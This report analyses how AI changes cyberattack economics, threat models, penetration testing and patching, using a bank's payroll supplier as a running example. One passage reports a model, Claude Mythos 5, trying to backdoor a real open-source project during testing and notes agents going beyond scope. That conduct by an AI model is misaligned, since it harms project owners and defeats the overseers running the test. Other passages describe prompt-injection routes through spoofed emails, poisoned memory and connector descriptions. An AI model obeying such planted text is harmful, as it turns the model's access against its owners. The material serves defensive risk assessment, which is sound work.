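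Models can also guess a good deal about possible attacks from general knowledge. In *GARAGE* (2026), models reconstructed possible attack paths for vehicles after researchers had removed all direct information about the attacks. The commercial models' reconstructions scored 59 out of 100 on average. Checking whether a path would work still took an expert with detailed knowledge of the system. That suggests a model can give an outsider plausible plans long before it can give them the inside facts. On the internet, however, an attacker can often check a plan by trying it.

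### Chains, retries and new patches

Scoring flaws one at a time misses attacks that combine them. Suppose the payroll site's error messages reveal usernames, its login page allows unlimited guesses, and any logged-in user can read the folder where the system puts exported files. A tester might rate each flaw as minor, yet an attacker could combine them to reach the salary file. Common Criteria already warns that several flaws together may justify a lower resistance rating than any one of them would alone.

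People have always been able to build such chains, but looking for them is tedious. A report with 40 minor findings allows 59,280 ordered chains of three (40 × 39 × 38), almost all of them useless. A model can consider many more of these than an expert, who tries only the few that look promising. According to EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting*, the latest models can combine low- and medium-severity findings into a credible full attack in minutes or hours. EY sells assurance services and gives no test results for this claim, but it is consistent with AISI's finding that Mythos linked minor flaws into a major breach. The threat model should therefore score whole paths to the salary file and stop dropping flaws just because each is minor.

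Easy retries also weaken the common argument that an attack can be left out of a threat model because it usually fails. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). How many attempts an attacker can make depends on where they make them. An attacker with a copy of the payroll software can fail thousands of times on a private machine without anyone noticing, then use the finished exploit once. On the supplier's live server, a few failures may get the attacker blocked.

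Experts disagree about which of these situations matters more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports their arguments about how many attacks an AI-assisted group would make in a year. Those who expected a large increase pointed to faster exploit development, automated reconnaissance and parallel work by team members. Others thought attackers would still be limited by the risk of being detected and identified, and by the need to check the models' output. The experts agreed moderately well about weaker models but disagreed widely about the strongest. For the payroll system, it seems reasonable to assume almost unlimited attempts on a copy and to set a separate, lower limit for the live server, based on how many failed attempts the supplier would notice in practice.

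A new patch also changes the score. The attacker no longer has to find the upload flaw, because the patch reveals it, and only has to exploit it. The threat model should therefore assume that every unpatched copy becomes easier to attack as soon as the maker releases a patch, even if the maker has published no details of the flaw.

### Why obscure targets become worth attacking

The attack-potential table scores the effort needed for one attack on one product. It has no row for the number of victims, so it leaves out the economic change that Zhuo and colleagues consider most important. Finding a flaw and building an exploit costs an attacker the same amount however many companies use the software. In the past, that made widely used software the more profitable target. Even if payroll software with 40 customers had many flaws, exploiting them might not have earned enough to cover the cost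 of finding them.

The attacker's expected profit is roughly:

profit = N × (p × v − c) − F

N is the number of companies that run the software, p is the chance of success at each, v is the average revenue from a success, c is the cost of attacking one company, and F is the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. The two attackers below use invented figures to show how the sum changes. For both, N is 40, p is 5% and v is $10,000.

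| | Expert without AI | Proficient user with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw and building the exploit (F) | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Attacking one company (c) | $200 | $20 |
| Expected profit from 40 companies | −$18,000 | $18,200 |
| Companies needed to make a profit | More than 100 | 3 |

The AI-assisted attacker can also profit at a much lower success rate. If p were 1%, the expected takings per company would be $100. The expert would lose money on every attempt, even with a finished exploit, while the AI-assisted attacker would still make $2,200 from the 40 companies. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that models can be effective without being expert hackers, because an attacker can tolerate many failures when each one costs so little.

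Guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows how rating schemes could reflect part of this. For certain kinds of secure hardware, it rates the effort needed to identify an attack separately from the effort needed to carry it out after, for example, someone has published a script. The final score adds the two ratings. That total describes the attack on the first victim fairly well, but attacking later victims takes only the second kind of effort. A company that is likely to be a later victim should therefore look at the second rating separately.

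Being small used to give a firm some protection against fraud. SC Media's commentary *AI now makes SMBs worth a hacker’s time* gives the example of an attacker who would not have spent three hours writing a convincing email to the financial controller of a 200-person manufacturer, but can now have a model write it in seconds. TechRadar's *The ascent of autonomous attacks and the race to contain them* adds that attackers once had to know a small firm existed before they could target it, whereas automated scanning now finds it for them. Both are opinion pieces, but Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, has given the same warning. IBTimes UK's *The Invisible Threat* quotes her as saying that criminals will target "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector".

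The formula leaves out the work that follows a break-in, such as negotiating ransoms and laundering money. A gang that can handle only ten victims a month gains little from breaking into 400. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI to reduce some of this work too, by reading a victim's files and working out what would be most damaging or valuable. But nobody has shown that the whole business scales as well as the break-ins do, so the sums above probably overstate the profit from very large campaigns.

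Even so, the bank should plan for attacks on many companies at once. If the same flaw exposes all 40 companies that use the payroll software, they will all call the maker's support line in the same week, and several may have hired the same incident-response firm. The bank's recovery plan should therefore not rely on immediate outside help.

### Routes through agents and connected tools

Attackers can get in through an organisation's own AI agents without exploiting a software flaw. Suppose the bank has an agent that reads messages from staff and updates payroll details. An outsider sends it an email that appears to come from an employee and tells it to change that employee's account number. If the agent complies, it uses its legitimate access to redirect the employee's salary to the attacker. Such an attack might score zero points on the Common Criteria scale.

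*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and describes several less obvious routes of attack. A document that an agent retrieves from the web can corrupt the agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. A compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to other agents that trust it. A connector, which links an agent to an outside tool or data source, can have hidden instructions in its description that cause the agent to send data elsewhere. The agent may have permission to take each step, so a check for forbidden actions can miss the attack.

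For each agent, the threat model has to record what outsiders can get it to read, what it remembers, which tools and other agents it can reach, and which credentials it uses. The credentials matter even if nobody deceives the agent. An intruder on the payroll server who finds the agent's stored access key can use the key directly, and the bank's logs may record all of the intruder's actions as the agent's.

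Ordinary software tools can give an attacker just as much access. Companies often sort suppliers into tiers by importance and examine the lowest tiers least. EY observes that they have often put the makers of ticketing, access-management and software-deployment tools in a low or medium tier. Such a tool may hold no salary data but have administrator access to every system that does. The bank would do better to rank a tool by what an attacker could reach from it than by its price or the data it stores.

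### Putting a date on the attacker budget

An attacker budget is the time, skill, computing power and number of attempts that a threat model assumes an attacker has. Most threat models either omit this budget or state it without a date. The bank can estimate a date from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It can take the strongest capability that developers now restrict or guard, use the lag to estimate when open-weight models will have it, and review its threat model before then.

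| Step | Entry in the bank's threat model |
|---|---|
| Strongest guarded capability | GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a fairly well-defended simulated network, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run |
| Starting date | 1 December 2026, when AISI published the result |
| Open-weight lag | 4 months |
| New attacker budget applies from | 1 April 2027 |
| Attacker's means from then on | One proficient person with $10,000, enough for about 59 runs |
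| Time the bank needs to change contracts and controls | 10 weeks |
| Latest date for the review | 21 January 2027 |

The review has to come early enough for the bank to act on it, so the last date falls ten weeks before the new budget applies. Ten weeks would be too short for a bank that needed six months to renegotiate with its supplier.

Four months is the short end of AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. A bank that used seven would get 1 July 2027. The shorter figure seems better for planning, because overestimating attackers for three months costs some money, while underestimating them leaves the bank exposed. The lag runs from when a model is released, not from when a test is published, so if an equally capable model had come out two months before AISI's results, the date would be 1 February. The lag may also be longer for difficult exploits, and an open model may make each run cheaper.

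At the review, the bank reconsiders the attack routes it had dropped. It had left out the upload flaw because an expert would need two months to find it, so it now restores that route and cuts the estimate to a day. It also drops its assumption that an intruder on the payroll server would struggle to understand the internal network, because AI models navigated an unfamiliar network without help in AISI's test. The bank can still leave out attacks that require someone to enter its data centre and open a machine. The test doesn't show that 59 runs would produce 59 break-ins, because nobody was defending AISI's simulated network.

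The date applies to criminals who have no special access. A state-backed group might have its own models or get past a developer's safeguards sooner, so a bank that expects such attackers should assume they already have the stronger budget. Some events should also trigger an earlier review, above all the release of an open-weight model that does unexpectedly well in cyber tests. The bank then repeats the calculation with the capability that developers are guarding by then.

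### Have attackers really changed?

Many security practitioners think that talk of a new kind of attacker is overdone. In Computer Weekly's *What frontier AI actually means for enterprise security*, a contributor from the research group Vedere Labs calls Mythos a "tempo shift" and argues that defenders already had more warnings about flaws than they could act on. The hard part, in the contributor's view, was working out which machines were affected, whether attackers could reach them and what to do first. Similarly, *The SMB cybersecurity squeeze* (2026), on the security company ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, describes AI as making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, though it also identifies new paths to company data.

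Evidence from actual attacks mostly supports keeping the parts of the bank's threat model that list attackers' goals and the usual entry routes. NCSC found that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting old weaknesses in internet-facing systems. Criminals still want money, and the salary file is worth the same to them whether a person or an AI finds the way in. It would be a mistake to neglect stolen passwords and unpatched servers to prepare for exotic zero-days.

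The Computer Weekly article also reports that the models are good at finding flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as leaked passwords, but worst at finding those where an attacker must know what the software is supposed to do. For example, if the payroll system lets a clerk approve a change to the clerk's own salary, the code may contain no obvious error, and only someone who knows the bank's rules would see the problem. The article was written when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the leading models, so a threat model shouldn't rely on this weakness lasting.

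But speed alone can change the scores. In the payroll example, the attacker's goal, the flaw and the way in are the same in both columns of the table, and the rating falls because the work takes a day instead of two months. The practitioners are right about which routes attackers prefer today. But people who build threat models also have to decide which routes they can safely ignore, and they have usually based that decision on how much work a route would take.

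## How much does a clean penetration test prove?

A penetration test has a budget, usually a few people for a week or two, which the bank can compare with the dated attacker budget in a threat model. Suppose the payroll supplier sends the bank a "clean" report on last month's test, meaning one that lists no serious flaw that is still open. How far it should reassure the bank depends on what the supplier let the testers attack and how much harder a real attacker might try.

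### From scope to retest

The supplier and the testing firm first agree a scope, the list of systems the testers may attack. Here it covers the payroll website and the server behind it. It excludes the connection into the bank, because testing it would also need the bank's permission, and the help desk, because the supplier doesn't want strangers tricking its staff. These exclusions are ordinary, but they leave two routes untested that a criminal might well prefer. Under the UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* standard, teams should base the scope on risk and data sensitivity, and revise it when the system or the threats change. A supplier that reuses last year's scope can easily leave out a server added since then.

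The rules of a test also limit what it can find. Testers normally may not delete data or take a service down, and they often work on a copy of the system to avoid disturbing the live one. The health agency's standard recommends copies that closely match the live system because they give more accurate findings. If the live server has a forgotten administrator account and the copy doesn't, testers working on the copy can't find the account.

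MHCLG's *How to do penetration tests*, the British housing ministry's instructions to its own teams, tells them to notify service providers in advance and suggests meeting the lead tester to confirm that the necessary access is in place. These steps help avoid wasted days, but the notice also alerts the people who would have to detect a real attack, so the test can't show whether they would detect one without warning.

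The supplier then buys a number of days. Two testers for five days each make ten tester-days, some of which go on mapping the system and writing up the results. MHCLG expects the lead tester to report critical flaws immediately and advises a meeting at the end of each day. In Britain's CHECK scheme, one named team leader is accountable for the test and contactable throughout, according to NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*. The bank would do well to talk to that person, because the list of findings may look the same whether the testers attacked the upload page for three days without success or ran out of time before they reached it.

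After the report, the supplier decides which flaws to fix and which to accept. In the retest, which may take half a day, the testers repeat the attacks that worked and confirm that they now fail. They don't usually search the system again. A clean report after a retest therefore describes one search of ten tester-days, plus a check that the supplier fixed the flaws it found.

### Ten testers on the same network

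Customers rarely learn what their testers missed, because they rarely pay a second team to attack the same system. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals to attack the same network, which belonged to a large university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines, most of them running Unix-like systems. Each tester received $2,000 and an ordinary student account, and agreed to work for at least 10 hours.

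The university scanned for known flaws every month, set repair deadlines by severity and managed patches strictly. Even so, all ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access.

Together, the ten testers found 49 distinct valid flaws, but each found only 3 to 13. The two most productive testers each found about 27% of the known total, and the average tester found about 14%. Eight of the ten found a remote console that let anyone take over Windows machines without a password. Six found a server controller with its factory password. Most other flaws were each found by only one or two testers.

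The overlap also gives a hint of how many flaws all ten testers missed. The testers made 69 valid submissions, of which 14 concerned the remote console and the server controller. The other 55 covered 47 flaws, so at least 39 of those flaws had a single finder. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next find will be new from the share of finds that have occurred only once. Here that is 39 out of 69, or 57%. An eleventh tester would probably have reported mostly new flaws, and the best testers' true share of the flaws was well below 27%.

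The testers had ten hours for 8,000 machines, or 4.5 seconds per machine, so they must have missed many flaws because they were looking elsewhere. They also had less time than usual, since most penetration tests last one to two weeks. A test of one payroll website should miss less. But customers do buy short tests of large networks, and a bank that receives one tester's report on such a network has probably seen a small and somewhat arbitrary selection of its flaws.

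Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the network, including their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other models running in parallel, and a checking stage tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. The better of two versions used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nine of the 11 flaws it submitted were valid (82%), and it came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. The scoring rewarded technical difficulty as well as severity. The agent would have come third if ranked only by number of valid flaws.

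The study's headline cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, is for the other version of the agent, which used only GPT-5. That version also submitted 11 flaws, but only 6 were valid, and it outscored five of the ten people. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Neither the $18 nor the $59 includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agent at all times, ready to stop it, or the university employee who monitored the network.

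ARTEMIS missed the remote console that eight people found, because it worked poorly with graphical screens. It reported minor faults in the same device and moved on. It also reported several failed logins as successful, because it misread the web server's redirect to the login page. The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. That suggests its main difficulty was noticing where to look.

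Both versions of ARTEMIS also found a flaw that no human tester did. An older server controller used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page, and the human testers gave up. The agents got in with a command-line tool that could connect anyway.

These models date from 2025 and are several generations old as of December 2026, so the agent's rank is a poor guide to what testing agents can do now. Four authors are affiliated with the AI security company Gray Swan AI, and OpenAI supported the work with an unrestricted gift. Those interests might bias the comparison between agents and people, but they have no obvious bearing on how little the people's findings overlapped.

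### The flaw a tester misses and an attacker finds

A short calculation shows how the difference in effort between tester and attacker limits what a clean test can mean. Take one flaw in the payroll website, and let λ be the rate at which someone searching the site finds it, per day of effort. If that rate stays constant, a tester who spends t days misses the flaw with probability e^(−λt). An attacker who spends r times as much effort finds it with probability 1 − e^(−λrt). If the two searches are independent, then:

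P(tester misses it and attacker finds it) = e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−λrt))

λ is unknown for a flaw that hasn't been found, so the table shows results for several values, assuming a test of ten tester-days. A flaw that takes 42 days to find on average has a λ of 1/42.

| Average effort needed to find the flaw | Attacker makes the same effort (r = 1) | Ten times the effort (r = 10) | A hundred times the effort (r = 100) |
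|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 14 days | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| 42 days | 17% | 72% | 79% |
| 217 days | 4% | 35% | 95% |
| 10,000 days | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The tester almost always catches the easy flaw, so it hardly matters how hard the attacker tries. The hardest flaw usually defeats both of them. The danger lies in between, and it moves towards harder flaws as the attacker's effort grows. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the worst case:

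maximum = (r / (r + 1)) × (r + 1)^(−1/r)

This is 25% for r = 1, about 72% for r = 10 and about 95% for r = 100. The formula depends only on the ratio between the two efforts, not on the length of the test.

These percentages assume that the flaw exists, but the bank doesn't know that, and a clean test is some evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the bank thought before the test that the site had a 50% chance of containing a 3-day flaw. A clean test cuts that probability to about 3%. For a 42-day flaw, it cuts the probability only from 50% to 44%. If that flaw exists, an attacker who makes ten times the tester's effort will find it 91% of the time, so the bank still faces about a 40% chance of a break-in by this route.

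A clean result is better evidence that the site doesn't have many such flaws. If the site had ten separate 42-day flaws, the testers would have found at least one 91% of the time.

An attacker with AI would not need to be rich to afford more effort than a typical test contains. Ten eight-hour tester-days at $60 an hour cost $4,800, which would pay for 28 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price in AISI's simulated research network. A run isn't equivalent to a tester-day, so 28 is not an estimate of r.

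The supplier can lower r again by giving its testers the same tools. But matching the attacker's effort still leaves a 25% chance in the worst case, and three times the attacker's effort leaves 11%. The testers have to find the flaw before the attacker does, and the supplier sets their budget without knowing the attacker's.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The calculation assumes that the tester and the attacker are equally likely to find the flaw in a day of work. That assumption failed in Lin and colleagues' study, where both agents found a flaw in the old server controller that ten people missed. If the supplier's testers all work through browsers, their λ for such a flaw is close to zero, and the chance that they miss it and an attacker finds it can be far above 72%. The same is true of flaws in systems outside the test's scope, which the testers have agreed not to touch.

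Other departures from the assumptions favour the defender. Searchers run out of ideas, so a hundred times the effort may not bring a hundred times as many chances of finding a flaw, especially if the extra effort comes from rerunning the same model. Alarms on the live server also limit how much an attacker can try, so high values of r are most plausible for widely sold software that attackers can study privately.

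The formula also assumes that the system stays the same after the test. When the supplier adds an upload feature in May, the clean result from April provides no evidence about that feature.

In 1996 Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield applied the same reasoning to accidental software failures. They asked how often a program could still fail after it had run for a time t and its makers had fixed every fault that appeared. A fault that causes failures at rate λ survives that period with probability e^(−λt), so it adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t). A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e × t), whatever the rates of the individual faults. With 10 faults and 100 days of use, that is at most one failure every 27 days on average.

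The penetration-test formula gives nearly the same bound, r/e per flaw, for an attacker who makes much less effort than the tester. At r = 0.01 this is 0.37%. At r = 10 it would be 370%, which is impossible for a probability, so the shortcut works only for attackers weaker than the tester. Bishop and Bloomfield had no reason to consider stronger attackers, because ordinary users don't search a program for its faults.

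In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explain why large programs become reliable more slowly than the standard model of a single bug predicts. Testing removes the bugs that appear often and leaves a great many that each appear rarely. The combined failure rate of these rare bugs falls roughly in inverse proportion to total testing time, so halving it takes about twice as much testing in total. An attacker who can search much longer than the testers did may find the rare bugs that remain.

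### What AI found in British government systems

In 2026 the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between NCSC and the technology ministry, held weekly hackathons in which staff used AI models to examine the published source code of nine government organisations. According to the centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, such code undergoes extensive scrutiny before publication. Over a month the teams still recorded 407 findings, some critical, and spent £13,000 on model usage.

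One critical flaw was in an automated process that supported an important digital service. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed code change, and the process would run them. The outsider might then have stolen access keys and altered the service's code. The usual protection against outsiders checked who had proposed the change, but not who had commented on it.

Dividing £13,000 by 407 gives £32 per finding, but each new, exploitable flaw must have cost more to find. Some findings were flaws the organisations already knew about and had contained in other ways, and the £13,000 doesn't cover the staff who built the tools and checked the results.

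Project Dromos later produced a larger count. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) cites UK Parliament documents that record 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (stores of a program's source code) across 18 departments, or about 2.5 per repository. The total combines two pilots and may include the hackathons' 407. In a Reuters report that CNA carried on 1 December 2026, a government spokesperson said that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The government is spending another £24 million to extend such defences to more systems.

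Outsiders can run the same kind of search. Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026) reports that Chris Nesbitt-Smith, of the security company ControlPlane, used a laptop and publicly available Claude models to examine 349 repositories from 33 British public bodies. About two-thirds had flaws, more than 100 of them serious. In the worst case, the body that handles planning appeals had accidentally published an access key that would have opened its staff's files, including personnel records.

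Nesbitt-Smith thought a routine review would have caught many of the problems. If so, neglected checks may explain much of what AI is finding in public code, and cheap AI searches are valuable here mainly because people actually run them.

AISI's search of its own systems is closer to a penetration test, because it included attacks on a running system. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's two-week exercise on a separate copy of the cloud platform that its researchers use. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. Staff tried three methods: asking a model to review the source code, letting an agent attack the platform on its own, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each action.

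The agent and the researcher-led search both found a five-step path that let one user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the path for less than £150, and model time for the whole exercise cost less than £1,000.

The source code review took the least work to set up but eventually took the most staff time. It produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical". Many described flaws that nobody could exploit in practice, or choices that AISI had made deliberately, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort them out.

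The exercise also partly tested AISI's alerting systems. A basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including the agent's repeated attempts to take on other identities.

None of these exercises can show that AI finds flaws human testers miss, because nobody gave human testers the same systems and the same time without AI. Earlier penetration tests of these systems, if there were any, may have covered different parts or ended before the developers introduced the flaws. A good human team might have found AISI's five-step path in two weeks. The hackathon's count also mixes new flaws with known ones, and any method would produce plenty of findings in a repository that nobody had examined closely for years.

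The government's searches examined code, whereas a penetration test examines a system in use. The official guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* says the risk to a live service depends more on its architecture, settings and access controls than on whether outsiders can read its source code. An attacker may get in through a server that still has its factory password even if the code has no flaws, and a flaw in the code may be harmless because the service never runs that part.

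A fair comparison would give human testers, AI agents and mixed teams equal budgets on copies of the same system, and have judges assess the findings without knowing who submitted them. Lin and colleagues came closest, but the models they tested are now old. Until someone repeats their study with current models, the government's results remain weak evidence of how much better AI is than a competent tester, though they are good evidence that many flaws survive existing checks and that AI can find some of them cheaply.

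### Testing more often, or harder

One proposed fix is to give human testers AI tools. Paul Chichester, NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that AI was helping the government find flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months" (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*). In the calculation above, AI tools raise the tester's effort without adding days to the contract. A bank buying such a test should ask which models the testers will use and how much they will spend on them, because a firm that runs one cheap model for an hour can also call its test AI-assisted.

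Another fix is to test whenever something changes, as well as once a year. The UK Health Security Agency's standard recommends building automated penetration testing tools into the software release process to catch common flaws earlier. The payroll supplier should run a test when it adds an upload feature or a connection to a customer. It also has reason to retest when attackers gain access to a new AI model, even if it has changed nothing itself.

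In continuous automated testing, software attacks the system all year round. IT之家's *英国政府用 AI 对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出 1300 多个安全漏洞* reports several experts' view that occasional scans such as Project Dromos can't keep up with attackers who search around the clock. That argument doesn't distinguish testing more often from doing more testing in total, so the table separates the two. It shows the average time before the supplier's tests find a flaw that a software update introduces at a random moment, assuming the same constant search rate as before.

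| Testing plan | Flaw that takes 3 days to find | Flaw that takes 42 days to find |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tester-days once a year | 6.4 months | 51 months |
| The same ten days spread over monthly tests | 3.6 months | 50 months |
| Monthly tests with ten times the total effort | 0.6 months | 5 months |

Spreading the same effort over the year nearly halves the time it takes to find the easy flaw but barely changes the time for the hard one. An automated service that runs the same shallow checks every night will find easy mistakes quickly but may miss the 42-day flaw for years. Against a determined attacker, most of the benefit of continuous testing must come from the extra effort that cheap computing makes affordable.

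That extra effort produces more reports, and someone has to check them. If a service sends the supplier 100 reports a month and an engineer needs two hours to check each one, checking takes 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. If 55% of the reports were valid, as with the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, 90 of those hours would go on false alarms, compared with 36 if 82% were valid. These rates come from an agent that had already tried to reproduce its findings. AISI's experience with source code review suggests that a tool that doesn't try to reproduce them can produce a much higher share of false alarms.

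The hackathon teams also found that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could confirm them, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. The most successful teams broke the work into narrow tasks. One team passed each repository through six stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's results. This process downgraded one flaw because a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every finding, and confirmed flaws joined the same repair queue as everything else. A supplier that can fix ten flaws a month gains little from learning about a hundred, and may be left with a detailed list of unfixed flaws that an attacker could use.

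Automated testers can also do damage. Even ordinary network scans can slow down or stop a service, and an agent may go beyond its scope. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model did this when it attacked a real project during a test. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) adds that the system under test can contain text that manipulates the agent, so an intruder already inside might turn the agent against its owner. Lin and colleagues avoided these problems with constant human supervision and three separate ways to stop the agent, but supervising an agent around the clock would cancel much of the saving from automation.

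Many of the people who recommend continuous or AI-driven testing also sell it. In *Securing federal AI*, Smith (2025) urges government agencies to adopt continuous scanning. Smith is a vice president at GitLab, whose products do this scanning. Anthropic promotes using AI to search for software flaws and sells the models that do it. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic says AI system identified thousands of critical software flaws*, the company acknowledges that the difficulty may increasingly shift to verifying, disclosing and repairing what the models find. Firms that sell annual tests by the day have the opposite incentive, to persuade customers that skilled people remain indispensable.

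CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of the EU's own institutions and has nothing to sell, also recommends AI-powered security testing, provided organisations adopt it responsibly. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* lists such testing as one of eight measures, alongside exposing fewer systems to attack and improving detection and response, which can still help when every tester has missed the flaw.

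## How quickly must patches go in, and what do patching records show?

After a flaw is found, it still has to be repaired, which for bought software usually means installing a patch. Once the patch is released, attackers race to exploit the flaw before users install it.

Suppose the maker of the payroll software releases a patch for the upload flaw. The supplier has to notice the announcement, find every machine that runs the program, test the patch on a copy, choose a time when nobody is running the payroll, install the patch and confirm that it worked. In a large company, somebody also has to approve the change.

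An attacker can study the same patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI makes this easier. For example, if the new upload page rejects a certain kind of file, the attacker can infer that the old page accepts it. The attacker then makes such a file, tries it on a private copy of the old version and adjusts it until the server runs it. The maker still has to publish the patch, because customers can't fix their copies without it and someone else may find the flaw independently.

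The exposure window is the time a system stays unpatched after a working exploit exists. With days counted from the patch's release:

exposure window = installation day − day the exploit was ready

If the patch goes in before the exploit is ready, the window is zero. An exploit that was ready a week before the patch is recorded as day −7.

| Exploit ready | Patch installed on day 3 | Installed on day 14 | Installed on day 30 |
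|---|---|---|---|
| Day −7 | 10 days | 21 days | 37 days |
| Day 1 | 2 days | 13 days | 29 days |
| Day 10 | 0 days | 4 days | 20 days |

A patching record contains only the date each patch was installed. A supplier's record could therefore look the same two years in a row even though its exposure windows grew because attackers had become faster at exploiting vulnerabilities.

### How fast both sides moved in 2025

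Google's researchers track time to exploit, which is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first use in an attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025 and concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

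That may be true, but a mean can't establish it. A few zero-days that attackers used secretly for months before a patch can pull the mean below zero. If attackers first exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, yet a team that patched within nine days would have fixed nine of the ten flaws before attackers used them. The mean also leaves out every flaw that nobody has exploited. A patching team would learn more from the share of flaws that attackers first used within, say, three days of the patch.

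The number of exploited flaws is rising too. The security company Rapid7 (2026) confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 or more in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier. That is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of flaws published each year.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its annual Data Breach Investigations Report, combines data from more than 13,000 organisations. They fully repaired only 26% of the KEV flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They repaired 58% on only some machines and 16% on none. The median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

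The 26% counts only full repairs. A company that patched 999 of its 1,000 affected laptops would count as having partly repaired the flaw, so the figure doesn't mean that companies left three-quarters of their machines unpatched. It covers old flaws as well as those CISA added to the catalogue in 2025.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a much shorter median of 9 days from data that the scanning company Qualys supplied to Verizon. It is probably shorter because Verizon measures the time until a company patches its last affected machine, whereas the Qualys data treats each flaw on each machine as a separate case. The 9-day median had not changed from the year before, but the share of cases still open after 28 days had risen to 35%, from 27% in 2024. About 9% of cases looked unlikely to close at all.

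The workload explains much of the decline. Cases in the Qualys data grew from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, although the number of organisations hardly changed. Teams patched more than ever but still fell behind. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI probably had little to do with the decline. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), the researchers also blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on attackers' AI. The 43 days are therefore best read as a baseline for how far behind organisations were before the models of 2026 arrived.

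Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) calls for "refinement, not revolution" in response to these figures, while Abbasi of Qualys argues that only automated repair at machine speed can close the gap. Qualys sells vulnerability management products, which is a reason for some caution about Abbasi's view.

### Did the patch wave come?

On 1 May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, told British organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". The reason, according to Black Kite's *NCSC Says the Patch Wave Is Coming* (2026), is that software of every kind carries decades of technical debt (shortcuts and old mistakes that nobody corrected), and AI models can find these faster than organisations can patch them. According to SQ Magazine, NCSC recommended automatic updates, a policy of updating by default, and hot patching, which installs a fix without restarting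 the machine.

The first counts after Whitehouse's warning did not clearly support the forecast. Krebs on Security (2026) counted a near-record 167 Microsoft fixes in April, before the warning. CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026), which counts slightly differently, lists 164 for April and 130 for May. But in July, the security site Assured reported a record batch from Microsoft.

The number of published flaws is clearer evidence. By mid-November, 2026 had seen 100,000 CVEs, or about 9,500 a month, which is 63% above the rate the Cisco engineer forecast in April. Some of the overload falls on people who receive reports of flaws. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), cites the examples of cURL, a widely used download tool, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, whose reward programmes shut down under the backlog.

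Disclosures have therefore surged. It is harder to say how many more patches any one company, such as the payroll supplier, has had to install, because the CVE count includes products it doesn't use and flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The count also doesn't separate flaws that AI found from those that people found.

### A backlog that takes two years to clear

Suppose the supplier's IT team can install 50 fixes a week and 45 arrive. Every fix goes in within days, and the supplier can show the bank a perfect record. Then 120 fixes a week arrive for eight weeks. The backlog grows by 70 a week and reaches 560. When arrivals fall back to 45, the team can clear only five fixes a week from the backlog, so it needs 112 weeks to catch up.

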